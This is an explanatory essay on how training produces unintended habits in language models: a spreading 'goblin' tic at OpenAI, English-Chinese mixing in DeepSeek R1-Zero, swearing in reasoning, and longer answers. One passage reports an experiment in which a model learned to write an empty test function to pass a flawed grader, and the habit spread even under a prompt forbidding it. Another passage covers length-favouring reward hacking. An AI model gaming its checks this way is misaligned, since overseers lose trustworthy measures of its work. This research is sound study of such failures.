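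The uplift also helps explain how the habit could grow unnoticed. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance that drives change in idealized RL takes a simple form:

$$\text{Cov}(\text{word}, r) = p(1-p)\,U$$

where $p$ is the share of answers containing the word. While the word is rare, the push is nearly proportional to $p$, and growth compounds like interest. A word that goes from one answer in 100,000 to one in 10,000 has become ten times as common, and hardly anyone will have seen it.

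The audit is stronger evidence of a cause in the pipeline than anything OpenAI published about GPT-4o. It concerns the scores that the model was trained on, and the same reward would have pushed the model toward creature words to a similar degree if training had been rerun.

### The same growth without the Nerdy prompt

The reward explained the goblin mentions in Nerdy responses but not the third of mentions that came from other responses. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. As the words became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same relative proportion without it, even though the reward applied only with the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from Nerdy responses to other responses.

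Equal relative growth is natural if both conditions draw on a shared tendency. Suppose the log-odds of using the word are $a$ without the Nerdy prompt and $a + b$ with it, where $b$ is the prompt's contribution. If training under Nerdy raises $a$ and leaves $b$ unchanged, both rates grow by nearly the same factor as long as they are small. For example, a rate of 1 in 1,000 under Nerdy might rise to 5 in 1,000, while a rate of 1 in 50,000 without it rises to 5 in 50,000. In absolute terms, almost all of the increase would be under Nerdy.

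Parallel growth could also have a shared cause, such as another reward that favored creature words in ordinary answers. A control run without the Nerdy reward would have settled this, but OpenAI did not report one. Transfer is still the better explanation, because the audit covered other reward signals and singled out the Nerdy one.

The figures by personality are harder to fit with equal growth. If use of the word had grown by the same factor in Nerdy and ordinary responses from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, Nerdy responses would have stayed two or three times as likely to contain it. Instead the ratio reached 78, which OpenAI did not explain. Perhaps its tracking covered only part of the training, or later stages suppressed the words more in ordinary responses than in Nerdy ones. Use rose steeply under Quirky and Friendly but fell under Efficient and Professional, which suggests that the habit spread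 most easily to other informal styles.

### From one model's answers to the next model's training data

OpenAI described a feedback loop that could spread the words beyond the Nerdy persona. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word, so the model writes that word more often during RL. OpenAI then reuses some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on them becomes even more likely to use the word. Preference data can have the same effect. The fine-tuning examples need not include the Nerdy prompt, so the next model can learn to use the word without it.

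A simple model shows how the two parts of the loop combine. Let $p_k$ be the rate of the word in release $k$, $h$ its rate in text written by people, $s$ the share of fine-tuning examples that the previous release wrote, and $a$ the factor by which RL multiplies the rate. Then

$$p_{k+1} = a\,[\,s\,p_k + (1-s)\,h\,]$$

Suppose, with invented values, that $a = 3$, $s = 0.5$ and $h = 1$ mention per 10,000 answers, and that the first model uses the word as often as people do. The next three releases then have rates of 3, 6 and 10.5 per 10,000. If the developer now removes the reward, so that $a = 1$, the following two releases still have rates of 5.75 and about 3.4, because they learn from model-written examples that overuse the word. If the developer instead keeps the reward but removes the word from those examples, the rate drops to 1.5 and stays there, still above the human rate.

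GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that something like this happened. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy excluded from the comparison. A search of its fine-tuning data turned up many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Checking context is important because a high count alone does not make a word a tic, as Wu and colleagues argue. They recommend reporting both the share of answers that contain the word and the share in which at least one use is unwarranted.

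It is still unclear how much the fine-tuning data contributed. OpenAI did not publish the number of contaminated examples or compare it with the number expected in ordinary text. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so its RL may also have included the Nerdy reward.

### Removing the reward and patching GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and use of creature words in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the reasoning version of the model, dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favored goblins from training and filtered out training data containing creature words.

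These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI employees began testing it in Codex, they noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction to Codex's standing prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Wired reported on the instruction on April 28, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI published its explanation the next day and included a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction.

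### What outsiders could measure

Arena, the company behind the Chatbot Arena voting site, plotted the use of creature words across GPT models in its own traffic and confirmed the rise. This corroboration is useful because it comes from different users on a site outside ChatGPT. Arena added no instruction against the words, so its users saw GPT-5.5 without OpenAI's patch. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post written just before OpenAI's explanation, quotes Arena's statement.

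The blogger's tests mostly failed to bring out the habit. They sent short prompts to five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, ten times each. Asked for a favorite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did. When asked an open question about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each produced one goblin and the later models produced none. The blogger took this as evidence against the idea that the habit came from RL from human feedback, but after OpenAI's post they added a note conceding that Scott Alexander had been right. Alexander, a blogger who writes as slatestarcodex, had guessed that a few human raters liked goblin imagery and that training had overemphasized their approval. OpenAI's account supports the second half of that guess, although OpenAI identified a reward signal rather than individual raters.

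Ten answers are too few to detect a habit like this one. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, ten answers will contain none about 90% of the time. The questions were also poorly suited, since a one-word reply has no room for a metaphor. A larger sample of ordinary explanations, such as Arena's traffic, is much more likely to reveal the habit.

There is little evidence on whether the fixes worked. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced the general release of a new family of models on July 9, more than two months after the company described its fixes, but nobody seems to have published a count of creature words for those models. Wu and colleagues, whose review runs to October 1, 2026 and includes GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest releases. For OpenAI's models, they had to rely largely on the company's stated goals, its chosen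 examples and individual users' impressions. Even a count showing that the goblins had disappeared would not reveal which fix mattered more, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together.

### Experiments on habits trained under one prompt

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a small version of the case in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They gave Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, the opening line of the Nerdy prompt and an instruction to include the word "Goblin", then had it answer thousands of ordinary requests. They fine-tuned models on those answers, each with a different system prompt, and counted mentions of goblins under the training prompt and under others.

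How far the habit spread to other prompts depended on the training prompt. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the Qwen model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. In another test, averaged over three training prompts, the rates were 63.8% under the training prompt and 0.4% under other prompts.

The order of training changed this result. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on the goblin answers with no system prompt, then trained it again under each of the three prompts. The rates were then 72.8% under the training prompt and 68.0% elsewhere. The first stage alone had produced a rate of 46.4% elsewhere, so the second stage added about 22 points. Without the first stage, the second had added almost nothing elsewhere.

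They propose that a habit spreads when training changes the model's default persona, which influences its behavior under every prompt, and tends not to spread when training changes a more local persona that particular prompts bring out. To test this, they measured, before training, how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default state. Across 15 prompts and four habits, the farther a prompt moved the activations, the more contained the habit tended to be. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

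This suggests an order of events in OpenAI's case that the company did not propose. ChatGPT was already mentioning goblins more often after GPT-5.1. If model-written examples had by then taught the default persona to do so, the effects of later training under the Nerdy persona would have spread more easily. This inference rests on much smaller models trained on examples that all contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's model learned from a reward that only favored goblins.

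A second experiment from Zhao and colleagues is closer in method because it used RL. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems whose grader had a loophole. The model could write its own test function, and an empty one earned full marks. The system prompt throughout training described the model as an expert Python programmer. Use of the loophole rose from zero to 49.8% under that prompt, to 41.8% with no system prompt, and to 53.6% under a prompt that forbade it. These are averages over three seeds, which varied so little that the habit must have spread in every run.

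That is the best available evidence on whether this kind of spread would happen again in a rerun. But it comes from a habit that earned the maximum reward, and a weaker preference, like the one for goblins, might spread less consistently.

The same researchers also tried to contain a habit by adding a penalty for any change in how the model behaves with no system prompt. In the fine-tuning experiment with the helpful-assistant prompt, goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0%. In the RL experiment, the model almost stopped using the loophole, even under the training prompt, and kept most of its gains in accuracy. With such a penalty, OpenAI could in principle have rewarded a nerdy style without changing ChatGPT's ordinary one.

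An instruction added after training, like the one in Codex, is a weaker remedy. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests, then prompted it to refuse them. Acceptance fell from 100% to 26.2%, but the original model had accepted none.

### Why goblins, and would another run have chosen them?

The audit shows that the Nerdy reward favored answers with goblins or gremlins over answers without them. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with other playful images, such as wizards or robots, so it is unclear whether the reward favored goblins and gremlins over those too.

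Training text is one possible source of the creature words. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a Hacker News discussion from March 2026, a commenter noted that engineers already talk about "gremlins in the machine" and suggested that models favor such metaphors because they express a complicated idea in one word. This would make creatures likely to appear in technical explanations, but it doesn't explain the raccoons and pigeons, or why "goblin" rose more than "gremlin", the more traditional word for a mysterious fault. The increases were measured as percentages, though, which also depend on how rare each word was at the start.

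In a parallel case, *The Ghost Couple* (2026) found that each family of models has its own default names for fictional characters. Gemini models favored Aris Thorne, up to 93% of the time, while GPT models favored Elara Voss. The task did not dictate these names, since many others would have worked equally well. The families differ in both their data and their random seeds, so the comparison cannot separate chance from training choices.

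The model could have started using the word by chance, and the loop could then have amplified it. This is an inference, not a finding by OpenAI, but a standard model in probability, the Pólya urn, shows how it would work. An urn starts with one ball marked "goblin" and one marked "wizard". Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same kind, and repeats. The share of "goblin" balls eventually settles at a value that differs from run to run, and every value is equally likely. In one run out of five, one of the two words ends up on more than 90% of the balls, although the rules treat both words the same. Training resembles the urn to the extent that words a model happens to use early become examples for later training. It differs in that the reward may score some words higher than others. That difference could itself be partly due to chance, since a reward model trained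 with another seed might have given higher scores to other images.

The habit's return in several releases is evidence against it arising separately by chance in each one. If each release had an independent 5% chance of developing it, the probability of seeing it in GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 would be 1 in 8,000. But these releases, like the flattering updates of GPT-4o, were not independent. They may have shared the Nerdy reward. The same sequence would also occur if the model started using "goblin" by chance in one run and the habit then passed to later releases through the data.

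Retraining only GPT-5.5 with a new seed would probably have produced goblins again, because they were already in its fine-tuning data. Retraining from before GPT-5.1, with the Nerdy reward in place, would probably have produced some playful tic, though not necessarily this one. OpenAI could find out by fine-tuning a model on data without creature words, applying the old reward with several seeds, and counting a wide range of playful words in each model's output. If every run favored goblins, the reward or the pretrained model must have caused it, but if the favored word varied between runs, it was due to chance.

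## Traits the reward does not score: language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI's Nerdy reward gave higher scores to answers containing creature words. DeepSeek's rewards for R1-Zero did not depend on which language it used, yet the model mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought. DeepSeek added a reward against mixing when it trained the next model, R1, and ran a small experiment to measure that reward's drawbacks. Later studies differ on whether mixing helps a model reason or is only a side effect of training.

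### Rewards for the answer and the format alone

DeepSeek started the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero directly from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The company skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human examples would limit the kinds of reasoning the model could discover. According to the preprint of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), every prompt asked for a reasoning process inside one pair of tags and an answer inside another. DeepSeek avoided reward models for these tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit flaws in reward models during long training. Instead, a program scored only correctness and format, so the language of the reasoning did not directly affect the score.

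R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Guo and colleagues found that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" also became five to seven times as common in its reasoning. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often wrote "I". DeepSeek did not publish how often R1-Zero mixed languages.

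Guo and colleagues suggest that the mixing might come from the base model's training data, which was mostly Chinese and English. The RL questions were also all in Chinese or English. That explains why the model mixed these two languages rather than others, but not why it switched in the middle of a chain of thought.

The training also did little to keep the model's style close to the base model's. GRPO penalizes a model for drifting from a reference copy, but DeepSeek gave this penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the copy with the latest model every 400 steps. A habit that had grown by then became part of the new reference, so the penalty no longer applied to it.

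### How mixing can grow without a reward for it

In an invented example, a model writes eight answers to one question. Four mix languages, and three of those are correct. The other four stay in one language, and two of those are correct. All eight use the required format, so only correctness affects the comparison. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. GRPO then assigns these advantages:

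| Answers | Correct (+0.775 each) | Wrong (−1.291 each) | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 3 | 1 | +1.03 |
| One language | 2 | 2 | −1.03 |

Because more of the mixed answers were correct, the net effect of the update is to make mixing more common. In general, if $m$ of the $G$ answers mix languages and $u$ do not, the sum for the mixed answers is

$$\sum_{\text{mixed}} A_i = \frac{m\,u}{G}\cdot\frac{q_m - q_u}{\sigma}$$

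where $q_m$ and $q_u$ are the shares of correct answers in the two sets and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign depends only on which set was correct more often. It makes no difference whether mixing caused the correct answers or merely accompanied them.

Luck alone can produce such a gap in a single group. Suppose that mixing has no effect and every answer has a 62.5% chance of being correct. Four mixed answers will then include more correct ones than four single-language answers about 36% of the time, fewer 36% of the time and the same number 28% of the time. Over thousands of groups these differences largely cancel, but what remains can still move the rate of mixing up or down. "Drift" here means this chance movement, by analogy with genetic drift, in which a neutral gene becomes common or disappears by chance.

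Retraining with different seeds could help distinguish the two explanations. Language mixing should increase under nearly every seed if it makes answers more accurate, but increase in some runs and decrease in others if it has no effect on accuracy.

### Translated examples and a reward for consistency

DeepSeek began R1's training with example answers. To make them, it had R1-Zero solve thousands of problems several times each, kept the readable solutions with correct answers, and discarded any that mixed languages. It then instructed DeepSeek-V3, its chat model, to polish the rest and translate the reasoning into the language of the question.

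In the RL stage after fine-tuning on these examples, DeepSeek added a language consistency reward:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words in the chain of thought}}$$

DeepSeek added the language reward directly to the other rewards. It later used the partly trained model to write about 600,000 reasoning examples for a second round of fine-tuning, and again removed those with mixed languages. The last RL stage also used the language reward, but DeepSeek reported that chains of thought still often mixed languages during that stage, particularly when the prompts were in several languages.

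One possible reason is that the language reward depends on the share of words in the target language, not on how often the text switches languages. In the invented example, the mixed answers were correct 25 percentage points more often. The language reward would outweigh that advantage only if more than a quarter of their words were in the other language. A chain of 1,000 words with ten in the other language loses only 0.01, so even a small gain in accuracy would make up for the loss.

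The language reward has a much larger effect when the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, because only the language reward then differs between them. If seven of eight correct answers are entirely in the target language and the eighth is 98% in it, GRPO divides by the standard deviation and turns this difference of 0.02 into an advantage of −2.65 for the eighth answer. The reward therefore discourages mixing most strongly on problems that the model always or never solves, and may do little on problems it sometimes solves.

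### What consistency cost

Guo and colleagues measured the effect of the language reward by training a much smaller model with and without it. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, has 7 billion parameters and had learned from R1's example answers. Language consistency gradually worsened during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Both versions were about equally accurate in mathematics, though the one trained with the reward was slightly less accurate in coding. DeepSeek accepted the lower accuracy because people found consistent reasoning easier to read.

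DeepSeek did not publish a version of R1 trained without the reward, so the experiment does not directly show that suppressing mixing made R1 less accurate, although other researchers often cite it as evidence of this. The experiment also shows only one curve per version, and the first section's examples of run-to-run variation suggest that a slight difference in coding scores could be chance. The steady decline in consistency is harder to explain by chance.

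The decline is also evidence about whether mixing would return in a rerun. The 7B model had a different base model from R1-Zero, and its fine-tuning examples had been filtered to remove mixed languages, but RL still increased the mixing. Clean examples were therefore not enough to prevent it, at least in this model.

### Mixing at each stage of training

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, measured how often ten models mixed English and Chinese, not counting formulas and variable names. They used MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in both languages. With English prompts, nearly all the models showed almost no mixing. The table gives some results for Chinese prompts.

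| Model | Training after pretraining | Answers with mixing | Switches per answer | Tokens in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, RL from human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | includes RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | includes RLVR | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT, RL from human feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
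| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR only | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | includes RLVR | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

Alibaba's Qwen models are consistent with the idea that fine-tuning and human feedback suppress mixing by favoring readable text, and that mixing can return under RLVR, which rewards only the outcome. Li and colleagues concluded that the RLVR stage triggers mixing, but called the claim preliminary because the models also differ in other ways. The drop in mixing from QwQ-32B-Preview to QwQ-32B may mean that Alibaba added a constraint on language, which would make heavy mixing a quirk of the preview release.

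They also followed one small model, Tina-Open-RS1, through RL with GRPO on problems in English. The model starts from a distilled version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters.

| RL step | Answers with mixing | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
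| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none |

This closely resembles the invented example. At the first four checkpoints the mixed answers scored higher, so GRPO would have made mixing more common. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 128 answers per checkpoint. If that was the sample size, each of those four gaps is between 1.5 and 3 standard errors from zero. The four gaps together are unlikely to be due to chance, though several answers to the same problem are not fully independent. The reversal at step 1,200 is well within sampling error.

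By step 1,800, every sampled answer mixed languages. GRPO then had no single-language answers to compare with the mixed ones, so the correctness reward could no longer strengthen or weaken the habit. A habit that spreads to every answer, whether because it was useful or by chance, tends to stay.

### Why R1 mixed languages more often than R1-Zero

The figures for the two DeepSeek models contradict the company's account. R1-Zero, trained without a reward against mixing, mixed languages on 10.9% of Chinese prompts, while R1, trained with one, did so on 27.1%. Neither mixed them on English prompts. With 500 problems, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points, so the 16.2-point gap is not sampling error. R1-Zero's rate was not clearly higher than DeepSeek-V3's 8.4%, so this part of the table is poor evidence that RLVR causes mixing.

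Li and colleagues left DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, out of their interpretation because it often rambled about irrelevant things and failed to stop. It mixed languages on 32.2% of Chinese prompts, which, taken at face value, would mean that RL reduced the habit.

They suggest that their results may differ from DeepSeek's because they used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. In training, R1-Zero's answers were sampled randomly, so they could include unlikely tokens. If each of 5,000 tokens had a 0.01% chance of switching languages, random sampling would produce at least one switch in about 39% of answers, and greedy decoding would produce none. DeepSeek could therefore have seen an occasional habit that was nearly absent from the test.

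Greedy decoding could explain R1-Zero's low rate, but it doesn't by itself explain R1's higher one. The table's other columns offer a clue, since R1-Zero averaged about two switches per mixed-language answer and R1 about 16. Yet only 0.38% of R1's text was in the other language, compared with 0.82% of R1-Zero's. R1 seems to have inserted single words or short phrases, while R1-Zero switched rarely but stayed in the other language for longer. R1 was the more consistent model by the measure DeepSeek rewarded, the share of words in the target language.

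R1's short switches may have been stock phrases. Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview inserted English phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer" into Chinese reasoning, perhaps because it had learned them from fine-tuning examples. If R1 learned similar phrases, they could often be the most likely next words, so greedy decoding would keep them. Nobody has published a comparison of R1 and R1-Zero under random sampling, which would test this. The researchers also used the DeepSeek models through an outside service, and faults in serving software can add stray foreign characters.

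### Useful strategy or unconstrained drift

Li and colleagues argue that language mixing is a deliberate strategy for better reasoning. In their main test, they gave QwQ-32B-Preview Chinese prompts and set the probability of English tokens to zero at every step, which forced the model to reason in Chinese. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points. If the constraint had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this large would be 0.0017, according to a paired test.

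The model's language switches often look sensible. It used English for technical terms and for words that are shorter or more precise than their Chinese equivalents. For example, "undefined" is one token, while two Chinese alternatives are two tokens each, and one of them can also mean "meaningless". But it also switched languages completely when it was stuck, and often still failed.

The same constraint had the opposite effect on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, the Chinese college entrance examination, where the model did better when it had to reason in Chinese. Li and colleagues think that its Chinese was stronger than its English on this material and that it switched to English out of habit. If so, the switching was not very strategic, though it could still be useful on average.

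They acknowledge that blocking a language may also reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to mixing. When English is blocked, a model that has learned to write an English term at some point must instead write a Chinese word that it rarely used there in training. In DeepSeek's ablation, by contrast, the model learned during training to stay in one language, and its accuracy in mathematics hardly changed. The two results are compatible if accuracy falls because of the sudden constraint rather than the use of one language.

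Li and colleagues also examined individual switches. They blocked a switch at one position, or forced one where the model was uncertain about the language, and checked whether the final answer changed. In their MATH500 data, a switch made no difference in about 80% of cases, helped in 10.5% and harmed in 9.2%. Substituting any word for another would change some answers for better or worse, because the rest of the reasoning then takes a different course. Since help and harm nearly balance, the average benefit of switching is small.

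Some language switches may still be predictably better than others. The researchers trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations to decide when to switch, and the model's accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on the Gaokao questions. The standard deviations across five random data splits were 1.01 and 2.12 points, so the gains are modest and uncertain.

Studies of more languages suggest that the language a model reasons in matters most. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Wang, Lange and colleagues had models solve logic puzzles in six languages while restricting their reasoning to particular scripts. For Hindi prompts, reasoning in Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to unrestricted reasoning. Latin or Chinese script also helped with Arabic and Japanese prompts. For English, French and Chinese prompts, the native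 script worked about as well as unrestricted reasoning, and a foreign one worked worse.

Allowing both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing only one of them. If alternating between languages were useful, allowing both scripts should have worked better. The same study cites earlier work on logic puzzles in which single-language answers were more accurate than mixed ones. It also found that R1 mixed languages despite its consistency reward, and that mixing increased with the difficulty of the task. Harder tasks also produce more errors, which complicates any comparison of mixed and unmixed answers.

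Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, analyzed more than 80,000 chains of thought, including some from models they had fine-tuned. They adjusted for difficulty, the model and how well resourced the language is. Correct answers were more common when English dominated the reasoning, when the model chose semantically accurate words as it switched languages, and when the languages were more evenly balanced. Frequent switching was associated with wrong answers.

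Balance and frequency sound similar but measure different things. For $N$ languages with shares $p_1, \dots, p_N$ of the text, the measure of balance is

$$M = \frac{1 - \sum_j p_j^2}{(N-1)\sum_j p_j^2}$$

which is 0 for one language and 1 for an even split. Frequency is the share of neighboring tokens that are in different languages. A chain with 500 tokens of Hindi followed by 500 tokens of English has perfect balance but only one switch. Models often quote or translate the question and then continue in a language they handle better, and this produces balance without frequent switching. The data are correlations, however, and in a first sample of 7,000 chains Lin and Jurgens had found no significant effect of frequency.

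### When reasoning moves into the dominant language

RL can also shift a model's reasoning almost entirely out of the prompt's language. In *Cross-lingual Collapse*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train small models on grade-school mathematics problems translated into Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian. In one run, the share of Llama-3.2-3B's words that were in Ukrainian fell from about 98% to 0.3%, while its accuracy on Ukrainian problems rose by 17.1 points to 70.9%. Most of the change in language happened between steps 100 and 250, when accuracy also rose sharply. Each correct English answer earned the full reward, so GRPO made English reasoning more common.

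This supports the view that RL selects a useful language. Rewarding Ukrainian words prevented the collapse but reduced the gain in accuracy, and the same happened in Korean. The reduction was about 5 to 10 points across these tests, far more than in DeepSeek's ablation. A likely reason is that the small Llama model was much better at mathematics in English than in Ukrainian, whereas DeepSeek's models had extensive training in both Chinese and English.

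Park and colleagues' results do not consistently fit their conclusion that the collapse is worse in languages with less training data. Before training, Llama's accuracy was 80.1% in English and 46.8% in Korean, a larger gap than between English and Ukrainian. Yet the share of Korean words fell by only 8.1 percentage points in the Korean run. Qwen-2.5-1.5B still wrote 99.3% of its words in Ukrainian after training on the same Ukrainian problems. Higher accuracy in English is therefore not enough to predict a collapse.

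Chance could account for some of this irregularity. GRPO can reinforce English only if the model already writes some answers in English and those answers are correct more often than the others in their groups. If few English answers appear early in training, the collapse may come late or not at all. The training data also matter. Qwen's share of Korean words on the grade-school problems stayed above 94% after shorter training on the easier set, but fell to 14.5% when Park and colleagues added harder problems and trained for longer.

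Overall, the evidence favors a modest version of the view that language mixing is a useful strategy. RL shifts reasoning toward whichever language more often leads to correct answers, and the shift can be large when the model is weak in the prompt's language. In models that are strong in both English and Chinese, switching between them seems to help only a little, and much of the mixing may come from neutral drift and learned phrases.

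Another run of R1-Zero's pipeline would probably have mixed languages to some extent. R1-Zero, the 7B model in DeepSeek's ablation, QwQ-32B-Preview and Tina all mixed languages after RL that rewarded correct answers, though the 7B model and Tina were both built on earlier training with R1's examples. It is harder to predict how much another run would have mixed languages and how stable the reasoning language would be across seeds, because mixing has only a small average benefit, which leaves more room for chance.

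### Swearing in reasoning text

In November 2026 Connor Frank of Vals, a company that analyzes AI models, reported that some new models swear in their chains of thought, the same unscored part of the answer where R1-Zero mixed languages. According to TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026), he searched for "fuck", its variants and a few milder expressions. Of 102 models, 88 never used any of them. MiMo V2.6 Pro, which the Chinese company Xiaomi released in September, swore in more than 8% of its transcripts.

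According to Day.Az's *ИИ удивил исследователей неожиданной реакцией на сложные задачи*, a Russian-language summary of the report, Vals examined more than 200,000 task attempts and found 635 with swearing. These came from 14 models, all released after July 15, 2026. MiMo swore most when it had to rebuild a program. The swearing almost never reached users, except in answers from one model, Inkling 2 Small.

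The timing suggests a common cause. Even if half of the 102 models were that recent, the probability that all 14 would be among them by chance is below 1 in 16,000. This overstates the evidence because models from the same developer are not independent, but unrelated accidents in 14 training runs are still unlikely. The habit was not entirely new. Hindustan Times' *LLMs are developing filthy mouths*, a reprint from The Economist, quotes a bug report from December 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude swore at a broken coding task. Each model made about 2,000 attempts on average, so a model that swears once in 10,000 attempts would usually be counted as never swearing.

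Frank doesn't know the cause. He guesses that developers now train models on harder tasks, which lead to more dead ends, and that models then reproduce the language people use when frustrated. Attempts with swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all attempts, which fits the idea that models swear when they are stuck.

RL does not necessarily remove a habit that accompanies failure, because GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same task. Suppose that a model never swears on easy tasks and solves half of them. On hard tasks, it solves a tenth and swears in one attempt out of five, whether or not it succeeds. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, attempts with swearing succeed 10% of the time and all attempts 30%. Within each task, however, swearing makes no difference to success, so a reward for correct answers would not make it more or less common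 on average. The gap between 12% and 39% could arise in the same way.

If attempts with swearing fail more often than other attempts at the same task, a reward for correctness should suppress the habit, and something else would have to explain its spread. Vals could test this by comparing the failure rates of attempts with and without swearing on each task. One possible explanation for the spread is fine-tuning on chains of thought from a model that already swears. A developer could count the swearing at successive checkpoints to see whether it was present before RL began.

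## Why some releases write longer answers

Answer length can change a great deal from one release to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) compared two releases on HealthBench, a test that grades answers in 5,000 realistic health conversations against rubrics. GPT-5.4's answers averaged 3,311 characters, about 24% more than GPT-5.2's average of 2,676. GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower, at 62.6% against 63.3%.

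Seven weeks later the order had reversed. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran an updated HealthBench on the latest versions of its earlier models. GPT-5.2's average hardly changed, at 2,645 characters, but GPT-5.4's fell to 2,275, 14% shorter than GPT-5.2's. OpenAI did not explain the drop. A change to the test would have to affect one model far more than the other, so OpenAI more likely updated GPT-5.4 or ran it with different settings. The company did misconfigure HealthBench for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and corrected the figures in September.

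If answer lengths have a standard deviation of 1,500 characters, the standard error of the difference between two averages of 5,000 conversations each is only 30 characters, so sampling error is not the problem here.

### Which releases became longer

The table uses the recomputed figures for OpenAI's models. The figures for the Instant models, the company's faster line, come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

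| Releases | Text counted | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Answer, characters | 2,904 | 4,222 | +45% |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Answer, characters | 4,222 | 2,645 | −37% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant | Answer, characters | 1,724 | 1,922 | +11% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Answer, characters | 2,313 | 1,764 | −24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 to R1-0528 | Reasoning, tokens | 12,000 | 23,000 | +92% |

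GPT-5.1 is the best candidate for a quirk, because the releases just before and after it wrote much shorter answers. It also wrote the longest answers on HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench for clinicians, at 4,863 characters compared with 3,616 for GPT-5 and 3,400 for GPT-5.2.

The figures in the last row are for reasoning text on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. VentureBeat reported them when DeepSeek updated R1. Reasoning can also become shorter. Willison quotes the testing company Artificial Analysis, which found that the September 2025 previews of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite used 24% and 50% fewer output tokens, respectively, than their predecessors in reasoning mode, counting both reasoning and answers.

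The length of a model's reasoning and the length of its answers need not change together. In OpenAI's tests of whether a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, GPT-5.4 Thinking's chains of thought were only slightly shorter than GPT-5 Thinking's. But on the recomputed HealthBench, GPT-5.4's answers were 22% shorter than GPT-5's.

### Raters and reward models that prefer length

People who rate answers often find complex ones hard to check, and a long answer looks thorough. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives this as one reason reward models learn to score long answers higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write more, whether or not the extra text helps.

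In early work described in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), Singhal and colleagues trained chat models on a reward that depended only on length. This reproduced most of the improvement that RL from human feedback had brought over supervised fine-tuning. Eisenstein and colleagues found that RL from human feedback greatly amplifies a slight tilt toward length in the preference data, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Automated judges also favor longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues corrected the AlpacaEval benchmark for length, its agreement with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

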